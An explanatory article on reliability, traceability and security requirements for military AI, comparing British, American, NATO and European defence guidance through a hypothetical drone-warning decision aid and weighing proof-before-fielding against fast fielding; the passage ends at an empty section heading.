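# Reliability, traceability and security requirements for military AI systems

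## What reliability, traceability and security mean for military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in surveillance images, suggest courses of action to commanders, plan supplies and steer uncrewed vehicles. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Some inform decisions about where to fire. Defence ministries therefore want AI systems to work correctly (reliability), leave a record that people can follow afterwards (traceability) and withstand interference from design to disposal (security).

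Britain has set out its version in some detail in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It covers uses ranging from object recognition in reconnaissance to language models in personnel offices, and the ministry describes it as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely across the department. In a cover note, the ministry concedes that the directive is closer to an "ideal end state" than to current practice because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Its definitions are still useful because they separate qualities that people often confuse in everyday speech.

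### An example: the drone-warning aid

A hypothetical example illustrates these terms. A military base that expects attacks by small drones installs a decision aid, which takes in radar tracks, images from a daylight camera and a thermal camera, and signals from a radio receiver. For each approaching object, the aid displays a label (drone, bird or crewed aircraft), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and advice to engage or hold fire. The crew commander decides, usually within half a minute, and only the crew can fire.

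The aid can go wrong in six ways, and the harm differs a great deal between them.

| What approaches | Label shown | Advice | Likely harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | Bird | Hold | The drone strikes the base and kills or wounds people there |
| Drone | Crewed aircraft | Hold | The same, after the crew has lost time calling a pilot who does not exist |
| Bird | Drone | Engage | Wasted ammunition, rounds landing outside the fence, a crew that stops believing the alarms |
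| Bird | Crewed aircraft | Hold | Distraction, little direct harm |
| Crewed aircraft | Drone | Engage | The crew kills everyone aboard, who may be civilians or their own side |
| Crewed aircraft | Bird | Hold | A hostile aircraft comes close without warning, or a friendly one strays into the line of fire |

If the aid advises engagement whenever its score for "drone" passes a set value, lowering that value catches more drones but endangers more pilots, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the aid separates drones from piloted aircraft perfectly, no setting prevents both missed drones and mistaken advice to engage a piloted aircraft.

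The aid is safety-critical, meaning its failure can directly cause death, serious injury or major damage. It is also mission-critical, meaning its failure can cause a mission to fail. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a working group from ministries, industry and universities, explains that the two ideas need separate treatment because safety engineers traditionally deal with accidents, while engineers who help aircraft survive in combat deal with hazards that an enemy creates on purpose. The aid faces both kinds of hazard, from a light aircraft that has strayed off course to a drone designed to be mistaken for a gull.

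An AI aid's errors can still cause harm when a human makes the decision. How much they matter depends on what other information the crew can consult. When AI advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends identifying the operator's other sources of information, and where those come from, to gauge how far the AI sways the decision. A commander with binoculars, a flight schedule and a line to air traffic control can overrule a wrong label, but if the screen is the only source at night, the AI's advice largely determines the decision.

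### Reliable, robust and secure

The Ministry of Defence considers an AI component reliable when it operates correctly, meaning that its behaviour achieves the intended outcome within acceptable performance criteria. Individual outputs may remain unpredictable. The aid can mislabel a few gulls and still be reliable if its error rates stay within limits set in advance.

Overall accuracy is a poor criterion. If 960 birds, 30 drones and 10 crewed aircraft approach the base in a month, a program that labels everything "bird" is right 96 per cent of the time but misses every attack. The criteria for the aid have to state a tolerable rate for each row of the table, with the tightest limits where errors can kill people.

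*Measuring Reliability*, an undated training card produced with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, sets a minimum for those criteria. An AI system that replaces people or an established method must perform at least as reliably as they did. The card also allows for a much higher threshold in combat than in training. To apply the minimum to the aid, somebody first has to measure how often a crew with a radar screen and binoculars confuses a drone with a bird.

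The UK Ministry of Defence considers a component robust if it responds appropriately to inputs its designers did not plan for, and accepts that nobody can feasibly list all such inputs beforehand. If a paraglider drifts towards the base and none of the aid's three labels fits, a fragile design displays the nearest label with a high score, whereas a robust one displays "unknown" and leaves the decision to the crew. The European Defence Agency's definition is stricter. It requires a system to keep its intended level of performance under any circumstances, and a system that displays "unknown" would arguably fail that test. The British definition is more workable, because no developer can promise undiminished performance on inputs that nobody foresaw.

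In the British scheme, security means protecting data against accidental loss, protecting the system against hostile action, and monitoring how AI components affect the security of the larger system around them. A failed disk that wipes the aid's model file, an intruder who alters that file, and a neighbouring program that feeds the aid corrupted radar tracks are all security problems. The three classic aims of information security apply to all of these: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody alters it without authority) and availability (those who need it can access it).

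The Ministry of Defence adds two related qualities. Resilience is the ability to manage a failure and recover from it, for instance by restarting the aid on a spare computer while the crew falls back on the radar. Maintainability is the ease with which engineers can fix errors and update the software as its surroundings change. The ministry also has an ethical principle called "Reliability", which also covers robustness and security, so "reliable AI" in a British document may mean AI that is reliable, robust and secure.

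### Learned components and the operational design domain

In conventional software, an engineer specifies the behaviour in code. For example, a rule might classify an object as a bird if it moves below a certain speed and its radar return shows a flapping motion. If the rule misclassifies an object, the engineer can find, read and change the relevant line.

A learned component has no such line. Developers collect thousands of examples and attach the correct label to each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels closely enough. These numbers together produce the behaviour, and no single one stands for "do not confuse helicopters with drones". The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that even designers who thoroughly understand how such a network learns may find it difficult or impossible to explain one of its decisions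 in human terms. It therefore relies on testing, which can establish how the system performs overall and what risk it carries even when people cannot explain individual outputs.

Test results are evidence of a system's reliability only under the conditions tested. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a US National Academies committee for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that fielded models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It gives the example of a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained no such object. This error matters little unless the label informs a targeting decision.

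Engineers therefore write down an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, time, weather, targets and task in which a system has been shown to work. The aid's ODD might cover one coastal base, day and night, with visibility above two kilometres, objects within five kilometres, six known types of drone and the region's seabirds. The Ministry of Defence warns that nobody should expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD, and that nobody can guarantee it will be free from error even inside it. The ministry also requires measures that limit a system's behaviour by place, time or function, which could mean that the aid gives no advice in fog.

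The operational design domain (ODD) separates reliability, which is performance within it, from robustness, which is performance outside it. Labelling a known drone on a clear evening tests reliability, while labelling a new type of drone in a snowstorm tests robustness.

This boundary is harder to work with in military use than in civilian use. According to the European Defence Agency, the ODD of a commercial aircraft stays mostly the same because regulators fix flight paths and procedures and announce changes well ahead. In war, an opponent deliberately changes the conditions. The agency's white paper gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The next morning, a fighter aircraft's detection model that had learned to tell batteries from vegetation may no longer find them.

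Civilian equipment raises a similar problem. When the British forces procure a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle containing AI, the Ministry of Defence requires them to identify how the military ODD differs from the original one and to test for the resulting drop in performance. The same reasoning would apply to the drone-warning aid if its model had first been used in an airport's bird-detection radar, since nobody there tries to make aircraft look like birds.

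### The American and NATO principles

The United States and NATO issued short statements of principle before the British directive. The United States adopted five principles in February 2020, listed in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*: AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six, two of which mean nearly the same as "traceable" and "reliable".

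Under the American "traceable" principle, relevant personnel were to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation were to be transparent and auditable. Under NATO's counterpart, "Explainability and Traceability", applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with checking mechanisms at national or alliance level. The American text is stronger on paperwork, since it names documentation and audit, while NATO's is stronger on official scrutiny. NATO's principle also combines two different properties, since a complete record of what a model did may not explain why it did it.

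The Department of Defense and NATO have nearly the same "reliable" principle. Both require AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within those uses throughout their life cycle. The Department of Defense wanted safety, security and effectiveness tested, while NATO lists safety, security and robustness and refers to established certification procedures. Both texts therefore treat security as part of reliability, and NATO cites the principle again when it commits members to protecting their AI from manipulation and sabotage. NATO's revised strategy keeps all six of its principles and adds work towards alliance-wide testing. A separate NATO policy text confirms that the principles also apply to autonomous systems that use AI.

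Neither "traceable" principle explicitly requires a record of what a system did on a particular occasion. The European Defence Agency includes this in its definition of traceability, which covers keeping track of data and events through development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. Officials who agree that military AI must be traceable may therefore have different records in mind.

### Three meanings of traceability

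Development traceability is a record that links each requirement to the data, model version, tests and release that address it. Decision traceability is a record that links an event during the system's use to the inputs, model version, output and human actions involved. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a single component, such as a set of images, a model or a piece of software.

An aid can have decision traceability but lack development traceability. Suppose it labels a light aircraft as a drone and the crew shoots the aircraft down. The log at the base records the radar track, the camera frames, the model version, the label with its score of 0.91, and the time of the commander's order to the second. But when investigators ask the contractor whether that version's training data included light aircraft, nobody knows, because the engineers overwrote the training set when they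 built the next version.

A second contractor could have the reverse problem. It can show which images address the requirement on light aircraft, which test checked that requirement and who approved the release. But the aid at the base stores only the last hour of data to save space, so the records from that night are gone by the time investigators arrive. They can establish what the aid should have done but not what it displayed to the crew.

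Both chains can look complete even when provenance is missing. The second contractor's records may lead to a folder of bird pictures but not show who took or labelled them, or whether anyone altered them on the way. The Ministry of Defence wants data provenance recorded from collection until the data enters the AI, partly to confirm that the data suits its purpose and meets legal and ethical obligations. The record is also meant to keep out weaknesses planted by an adversary, so provenance serves security as well as traceability.

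Suppliers often document a model in a "model card", a short statement of its purpose, performance and known weaknesses. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the British ministry's guidance for industry, notes that model cards alone do not reveal enough about the risks, and that suppliers also need data cards and system cards. A model card for the aid could report how well the network separates birds from drones in test images, but it might contain nothing about the radar that feeds the network or the crew that reads the screen.

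### The life cycle

All of these demands apply throughout a system's life. During planning, the aid's sponsors decide whether AI suits the job and who is responsible for the risk. The requirements then specify what the aid must achieve, where, and with what error rates. The data stage supplies labelled tracks and pictures, which the Ministry of Defence wants in three independent sets: one to train the model, one for the developers to decide when to stop training, and one for a separate team to verify the result. After training, the model is tested first on the developers' computers and then, in the European Defence Agency's scheme, on the hardware that will run it in service.

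Fielding gives the aid to a crew who have learned its limits. Monitoring follows, because the birds change with the seasons and the enemy changes its drones. Performance can fall as conditions move away from the training data, which engineers call drift. Updating the model means repeating the data, training and testing stages. At retirement, somebody has to decide what to keep and what to destroy. The old model file remains sensitive, because under the British rules a model built from classified data carries at least the same classification.

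Using monitoring results to guide further training departs from older testing practice. The US Air Force traditionally tested aircraft and missiles in two separate phases before clearing them for use. Developmental testing checked whether the system met its specification, and then operational testing checked whether ordinary units could accomplish the mission with it. The National Academies committee found that this sequence served most weapons well for 70 years but fails for AI, which needs repeated training and evaluation as conditions change.

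### When the qualities conflict

A supplier cannot always maximise reliability, traceability and security together. For example, the maker of the aid's operating system may discover a security hole and release a fix. The fix might also slightly change how the computer processes camera images, in which case the existing test results apply only to the old configuration. The Ministry of Defence requires a fresh demonstration of satisfactory performance after any substantive change to the host system, and it gives operating systems as an example. Until the new tests finish, the base can run either the unpatched aid, which has a known security hole, or the patched one, whose error rates are unknown.

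Logs also create a conflict between traceability and security. The record that would let investigators reconstruct the 4.12 shooting also reveals the radar's range, which drones the model recognises and the score at which the crew tends to fire. An enemy who steals the log can learn from it how to approach. The Ministry of Defence requires developers to consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they explain a system to outsiders, and recommends other ways to reach sufficient understanding where full visibility is impossible. This leaves a gap in auditing, because the independent examiner may lack clearance to read the log.

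Speed is probably the most serious source of conflict between the requirements. If the enemy repaints its drones, the recognition aid becomes less reliable every day that the old model stays in service. Retraining overnight could restore its performance, but a model that learns new examples can lose old skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The new version might recognise the repainted drones but start mislabelling helicopters. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after every update. The European Defence Agency doubts that forces can always repeat the full cycle in the time a mission allows, and calls for new approval methods that weigh the safety of the system and its users against the mission's aims.

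Three views differ on how much proof a military AI system needs, who should check it and when. Advocates of proof before fielding want evidence that a system meets its requirements before any unit relies on it. Advocates of fast fielding argue that delay also causes deaths, and that forces learn most about a system by testing it in use. Advocates of binding international rules argue that armed forces should not be the only judges of their own evidence, and want states to accept common legal limits.

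## The case for proof before fielding

Advocates of proof before fielding want military AI to meet the standard that engineers already apply to other dangerous machinery, including an independent check of the builders' evidence. Under that standard, the armed forces would not field a system whose builders cannot produce the evidence.

The main reason to require proof before fielding is that the worst errors are irreversible. If a crew shoots down a light aircraft on bad advice, a better version next month can't help the people aboard, who never agreed to take part in a trial. The danger grows when many bases use the same software. Fifty bases with the same version of the drone-warning aid all share its flaws, whereas fifty crews with binoculars tend to make different mistakes on different nights.

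Some evidence can also be collected only early in development. The Ministry of Defence warns that teams may have to start collecting safety evidence at the earliest stages because many AI applications and their data sets are so large and complex. The contractor that overwrote its training set can no longer produce that evidence. A unit that has given up its old way of spotting drones is also left exposed if it has to switch off a faulty aid.

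### The British duties, stage by stage

The ministry's directive, JSP 936, sets out what this view would require of a project. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice that teams apply as far as they can. A single task often includes both.

During the requirements stage, a team must carry out a hazard analysis to identify the new dangers the AI brings. It must pass these to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, who write further requirements to contain them. With the aid, for example, a helicopter hovering head-on might look like a large drone to the thermal camera, so the engineers could require that the aid never advise engagement on the thermal image alone. The ministry recommends, but does not require, that the analysis also cover failures in the data.

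The team must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. To do this, it must use three independent data sets, one each for training, testing and verification. Collecting the verification data separately from the training data is only recommended, "where possible".

Suppose the contractor records 9,000 approaches at one base in one October and splits them at random into three sets. All three contain the same autumn light, the same camera and the same flock of gulls. A model that has learned to depend on any of these will pass verification and may fail in spring. A verification team that made its own recordings in March would have a fair chance of catching the problem.

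Tests must cover the operational design domain (ODD), including its edges and realistic unusual cases. The team must also show that the system behaves safely outside the ODD. The aid's ODD requires visibility above two kilometres, so testers would try it at 2.1 kilometres, at 1.9 and in thick fog. The aid doesn't have to label correctly in the fog. It passes if it displays "unknown" or gives no advice, and fails if it recommends shooting with high confidence. The required level of ODD coverage is not specified, and teams should justify when they stop testing with their own measures of coverage.

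When a system is retrained, the ministry requires the tests of old and new behaviour mentioned earlier, and it suggests regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests. For example, engineers who retrain the aid on repainted drones would also rerun every helicopter test that the previous version passed.

Once the system is in use, the unit must monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings, which can change at different times. If a new species of seabird settles near the base, the aid has left its ODD even if it has not yet made an error, and the crew has a chance to act before it does. The ministry lets the team decide how often to make both checks. It also recommends that an expert check the AI's output before important or risky decisions, but this would be difficult in the half-minute that the aid's crew usually has.

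If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Deployment or development must also stop when severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. The halt itself must be safe. The base must therefore keep its crew in practice with radar and binoculars so that they can manage when the aid is withdrawn.

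### Who approves, and when to refuse

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating based on the likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines who approves it. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a department-wide body such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation running the project can approve moderate and minor ones.

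The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so project teams have some room to lower it. The aid's main safeguard is the commander, who can overrule a wrong label. If the team counts the commander as fully effective, the residual risk falls and a more junior official can approve the aid. But a commander who must rely on the screen alone at night is a weak safeguard. Before anyone uses that safeguard to lower the rating, an advocate of proof would therefore ask for a trial that measures how often real crews catch wrong labels.

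The strictest provision is paragraph 206. The ministry lists reasons AI is harder to check than ordinary software, including imprecise requirements, weaker traceability, excessive complexity and behaviour that is unpredictable or changes over time. It calls the result "assurance risk", the risk that comes from the checking process itself. The ministry says this risk will be too great in some applications, and "in such cases AI must not be adopted".

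This puts the burden of proof on the builder. Under paragraph 206, officials can refuse the aid solely because nobody can tell how often it mislabels helicopters, even if no one has ever seen it fail.

However, the paragraph sets no threshold for "too much risk", so the directive gives officials the authority to refuse but does not specify when they must. The ministry also accepts that some AI applications cannot meet every requirement, and it lets their teams tailor the rules if they assess and manage the additional risk. A determined project team could use this to avoid a refusal.

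### Matching rigour to control

The directive builds on older safety standards. Defence Standard 00-056 covers the safety management of whole systems and defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts. The ministry expects safety-related AI to comply with both where appropriate, but notes that the only AI covered by 00-055 is machine learning, so other kinds may need additional rules.

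The American counterpart, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, contains a method for deciding how much safety work software needs. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. Likelihood is hard to estimate for software, because a new program has no failure history and does not wear out like a bearing. The standard therefore replaces likelihood with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment.

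Engineers first rate the worst credible accident on a four-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. Any accident that could kill someone is catastrophic. They then place the software in one of five control categories. A matrix combines the two ratings into a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding. The index determines the required analysis and testing, which the standard calls the level of rigour.

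The aid's worst accident is catastrophic because its advice could lead a crew to shoot down an aircraft. Its index therefore depends on its role:

| Degree of control | The aid in that role | Index | Work required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | It fires a gun and nobody can step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | It fires after a delay in which an independent safeguard can stop it, or its display is all that the crew has and they must act at once | 1 | The same |
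| Redundant, fault-tolerant | It advises a crew that has several independent ways to check | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Influential | It shows where gulls gathered last week, which the crew may bear in mind | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | It counts birds for an annual wildlife survey | 5 | None |

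An automatic trigger clearly needs the most demanding work. An advisory aid arguably gets an index of 2 if the crew has independent ways to check it. Without those checks, the same software moves up to 1, the same index as the automatic trigger. Having a human make the decision therefore reduces the rigour required of an advisory system only if that person has another way of knowing what is out there.

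The extra work that the matrix requires at index 1, its top level of rigour, is code analysis. This technique works poorly on learned components, which are the part most likely to cause the accident. Engineers can analyse the code that runs a neural network, but that code does not determine how the network labels a helicopter.

If a program does not finish the tasks for index 1, its engineers record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and the system can still go ahead only if an official with the necessary authority accepts that risk. The American method is therefore less strict than paragraph 206, because it lets an official accept a risk that nobody has measured.

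LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, raise a different complaint, that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which protective measures suit which level of risk. They propose borrowing some from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. The American services have a supplementary guide to the software tasks in MIL-STD-882E, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

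The standard dates from May 2012, before most current military AI existed. The Pentagon has amended it but seems not to have replaced it. In conference slides titled *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported that Change 1 had come out in September 2023 to meet commitments on reducing civilian harm. They said a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the department had not yet decided whether to revise it (as 882F), cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023), lists the amended version as current. The US Air Force (2026) still used Change 1 and its five control categories in a supplement dated 1 May.

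### Assurance cases

Once the hazard analysis and tests are complete, someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a plain-language booklet from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and arranging it in a logical argument that helps people decide. The international definition, which NCC Group (2026) quotes in slides, also includes assumptions. These are needed because a test result supports a claim about the system in use only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

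A team from the US Department of Defense, the non-profit research company MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory has developed a version for military AI. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), starts from one top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers then break this into smaller claims that they can support separately.

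The aid's case might include these three:

- The aid almost never labels a crewed aircraft as a drone. The evidence is a separate team's tests with helicopters and light aircraft, and the assumption is that those aircraft resemble the ones that fly near the base.
- The crew can overrule a wrong label in time. The evidence is a set of trials with real crews, and the assumption is that they have other information to hand.
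- The base will notice if performance falls. The evidence is a monitoring plan that names who checks what and how often, and the assumption is that somebody finds out afterwards what each object really was.

This layout makes gaps visible. If the team flew every helicopter test in daylight, a reviewer can see that nothing supports the first claim at night. The same gap is easy to miss in a stack of test reports with a good overall score.

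The framework has three phases. In the first, developers define the claims, the evidence each one needs and the people who may accept the case. In the second, they test, fix and retest the system, which cannot move on until those people accept the top-level claim. In the third, after fielding, the unit monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Approval lapses if this monitoring and reassessment stop.

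Kapusta and colleagues also answer the objection that proof takes too long. Safety, cybersecurity, legal and performance reviews now run separately, and each may make developers repeat tests or rewrite reports. Separate reviews can also miss dangers that fall between them. For example, penetration testers may look for ordinary software flaws without trying a doctored image, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without considering what a doctored image would make it do. The robot could then pass both reviews and still be unsafe. A single case could reuse the existing reports and show that this test was missing.

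This is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of time saved. It only outlines each step and acknowledges that programs need more detail before they can use the framework. It also sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, so two programs could follow the framework faithfully and field systems with very different error rates.

Reviewers may disagree as well. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions with people involved in certifying autonomous machinery. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but no objective criteria guarantee this. Auditors also need a high level of expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide the inner part of their argument to protect trade secrets. Assurance cases still depend on judgement, though they make it easier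 to examine.

### What a system must never do

Most requirements describe what a system has to achieve. Fasano and Silva (2026) argue in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, that autonomous systems also need negative requirements, which describe what a system must not do under any conditions. These include forbidden actions, safety boundaries and conditions for aborting a mission. The thesis focuses on uncrewed submarines, whose operators often cannot contact them in time to prevent a mistake.

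One proposal is to put the mission software in one container, next to a separate "sidecar" that enforces the prohibitions. Engineers can retrain or replace the mission software as often as they like, but they test every new version against the same prohibitions. Each prohibition has to trace back to a particular hazard or policy.

A sidecar for the drone-warning aid might block advice to engage any object broadcasting a civil aircraft's identification signal. Engineers could write this as an ordinary rule, read it and test it exhaustively, which they cannot do with the neural network. This appeals to advocates of proof because it moves part of the safety argument from the learned component to one that established methods can check.

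However, a sidecar can enforce a prohibition only if it can detect the forbidden situation. It can enforce "Never advise shooting at an object that sends a civil signal", but a light aircraft with a broken transmitter would get past that rule. The intended rule is "Never advise shooting at a crewed aircraft", and to enforce it the sidecar would have to know which objects are crewed aircraft, which is the problem the network was there to solve. Fasano and Silva did not build or test anything, and they call for future trials in real programs.

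Similar ideas appear in work on AI agents, which plan and carry out steps towards a goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies several assumptions of ordinary testing that such agents challenge, including that testers can specify the system's behaviour, that the system will repeat that behaviour, and that the evidence stays current. The paper's remedies include "executable constraints". Under a strict reading of paragraph 206, an agent that breaks these assumptions would be kept out of high-risk uses until a remedy of this kind has been shown to work.

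### Whether the rules can be carried out

Critics can object that this regime does not yet exist. The cover note to JSP 936 calls it an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot fully comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. On a generous reading, a team could field a system with a plan to comply instead of proof.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports the critics. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report, records that every component organisation has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for the organisation's compliance. These nominations create accountability but do not show that any particular system has passed its tests. Burges Salmon reports that in 2026 the Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which follows the system life cycle and indicates what evidence the ministry expects.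 The risk-assessment toolkit in Part 2 of the directive was not public when *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a military ethics tool, described it, so outsiders cannot easily check how a project arrived at its rating.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) identifies another constraint, a shortage of the in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure needed to assure AI at scale.

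Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) and identified eight areas of difficulty, beginning with the adequacy of evidence and argument. A machine-written summary of their paper, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, also mentions human-AI interaction and ethics. According to the summary, they consider the directive a sound basis for governance that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

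The ministry has also yet to write the directive's duties on monitoring and modification into its contracts, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a September 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. For the drone-warning aid, this could mean that the base must watch for falling performance but the supplier does not have to retrain the model or hand over the data. The brief recommends redesigning contracts around how AI works and developing a market of trusted suppliers and assurers.

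*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests the Pentagon's rules for buying software against a hypothetical scenario. It concludes that the rules, together with supplementary guidance on testing AI, explicitly cover acceptable performance and the conditions under which a program must measure it. Fasano and Silva, however, find no structured method for writing and testing prohibitions. Both findings can be right, since guidance may cover how well a system should perform without covering how to rule out particular behaviour.

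Advocates of proof can reasonably answer that many of the duties need discipline more than new science. A contractor can already keep its verification data separate, rerun old tests after retraining and write down who has the authority to switch the system off. Other duties, such as showing that tests have covered enough of the ODD, lack settled methods. But if nobody knows how to check a system that could kill people, that is a reason to keep it out of service or confine it to a less dangerous role. The same gap would be a poor reason to reject an AI tool that sorts spare parts, and the ministry asks for effort in proportion to the application.

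The objection is stronger when applied to the directive's authority, which may weaken if teams routinely postpone following its rules. The ministry's leadership is also now pressing for speed. The directive is due for review at least every two years, so the current version is due by November 2026. No replacement appears to have come out by early October. In June, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the defence secretary and senior military and civilian leaders, promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, but gave no date and did not mention JSP 936.

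The letter also commits the ministry to exploring, with Britain's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Faster tests would remove one of the main practical obstacles to proof before fielding. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because the ministry asks teams in its directive to assure AI within the system that uses it. A quick evaluation of the aid's model could show how well it separates gulls from drones in recorded images, but only a trial at the base, with the base's own radar and crew, would show whether the commander notices when the model is wrong.

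## The case for fast fielding and testing in use

Advocates of fast fielding argue that waiting can cause deaths. Suppose the enemy repaints its drones, and the drone-warning aid now mistakes three in ten of them for birds. The contractor has retrained the model, and the new version seems to miss only one in ten. If 30 drones a month approach the base, a six-month approval process lets about 36 more drones past the aid than an immediate switch would. The deaths those drones cause don't appear in test reports. Advocates add that officials can expect an inquiry if they approve a faulty version but usually not if they delay a good one, which pushes approval systems towards caution even when caution leads to more deaths.

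A test range also cannot reproduce wartime conditions. Testers don't know what paint scheme the enemy will use next month, and a tester flying a drone on a schedule behaves differently from an enemy trying to get through. Crews using an early version can send back recordings of real attacks and report problems that laboratory tests would have missed, such as an alarm that nobody can hear over the generators. This is what advocates mean when they claim that software improves through use. Their claim fits the National Academies committee's finding that AI needs repeated training and evaluation as conditions change.

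Long approval can also leave forces with obsolete equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon expected 79 of its major weapons programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The average was about 10 years in 2019, shortly before the department rewrote its rules to go faster. Major weapons programs take longer than software, so this average is a poor guide to how long an AI update needs. But an AI model chosen at the start of such a program would be very old by the end.

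The example of the repainted drones also shows a weakness in the argument. The "one in ten" figure had to come from a test, and the figure of 36 drones leaves out any helicopters that the new version might label as drones. Fast fielding therefore needs tests too, and the dispute is over how many must come before use. A careful advocate might run the new version beside the old one for two weeks without showing the crew its output, compare their labels, and only then let it advise the crew.

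### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The United States has turned much of this reasoning into policy. The Department of Defense, whose secondary name has been the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, or estimate either risk.

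Hegseth's most concrete target is for the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to reach users within 30 days of public release. He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to arrange this with suppliers. The department is to treat meeting this target as a primary criterion when it buys models.

The drone-warning aid uses a small specialised network, so the 30-day target would not apply to it directly. The target matters more for AI agents. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven flagship projects, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. If such an agent runs on a commercial model, replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour everywhere it is used at once. Anyone who wants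 to meet the deployment target has at most 30 days to find out how the behaviour has changed.

Hegseth also lists "blockers" to eliminate, including test and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute and send other obstacles to more senior officials. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

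The board can waive requirements that exist only as department policy, but not those set by statute. For example, it cannot waive Congress's requirement that the Pentagon's independent test office approve operational test plans for major programs. The public text of the strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or to record what a waived test would have measured, so outsiders may struggle to learn whether a waiver did any harm.

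The department's planned measures of success are another problem. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not error rate, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and impact. A crew that consulted the aid about every approaching object would produce high usage figures even if the aid often mislabelled helicopters. The measure of mission impact would reflect those errors only if someone chose to count them.

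The strategy's requirement for modular designs is easier to defend. Program managers must buy systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can replace one part without the main contractor's help. The base could then replace a poor thermal-image classifier with a better one in weeks, though it would still have to retest the whole aid.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

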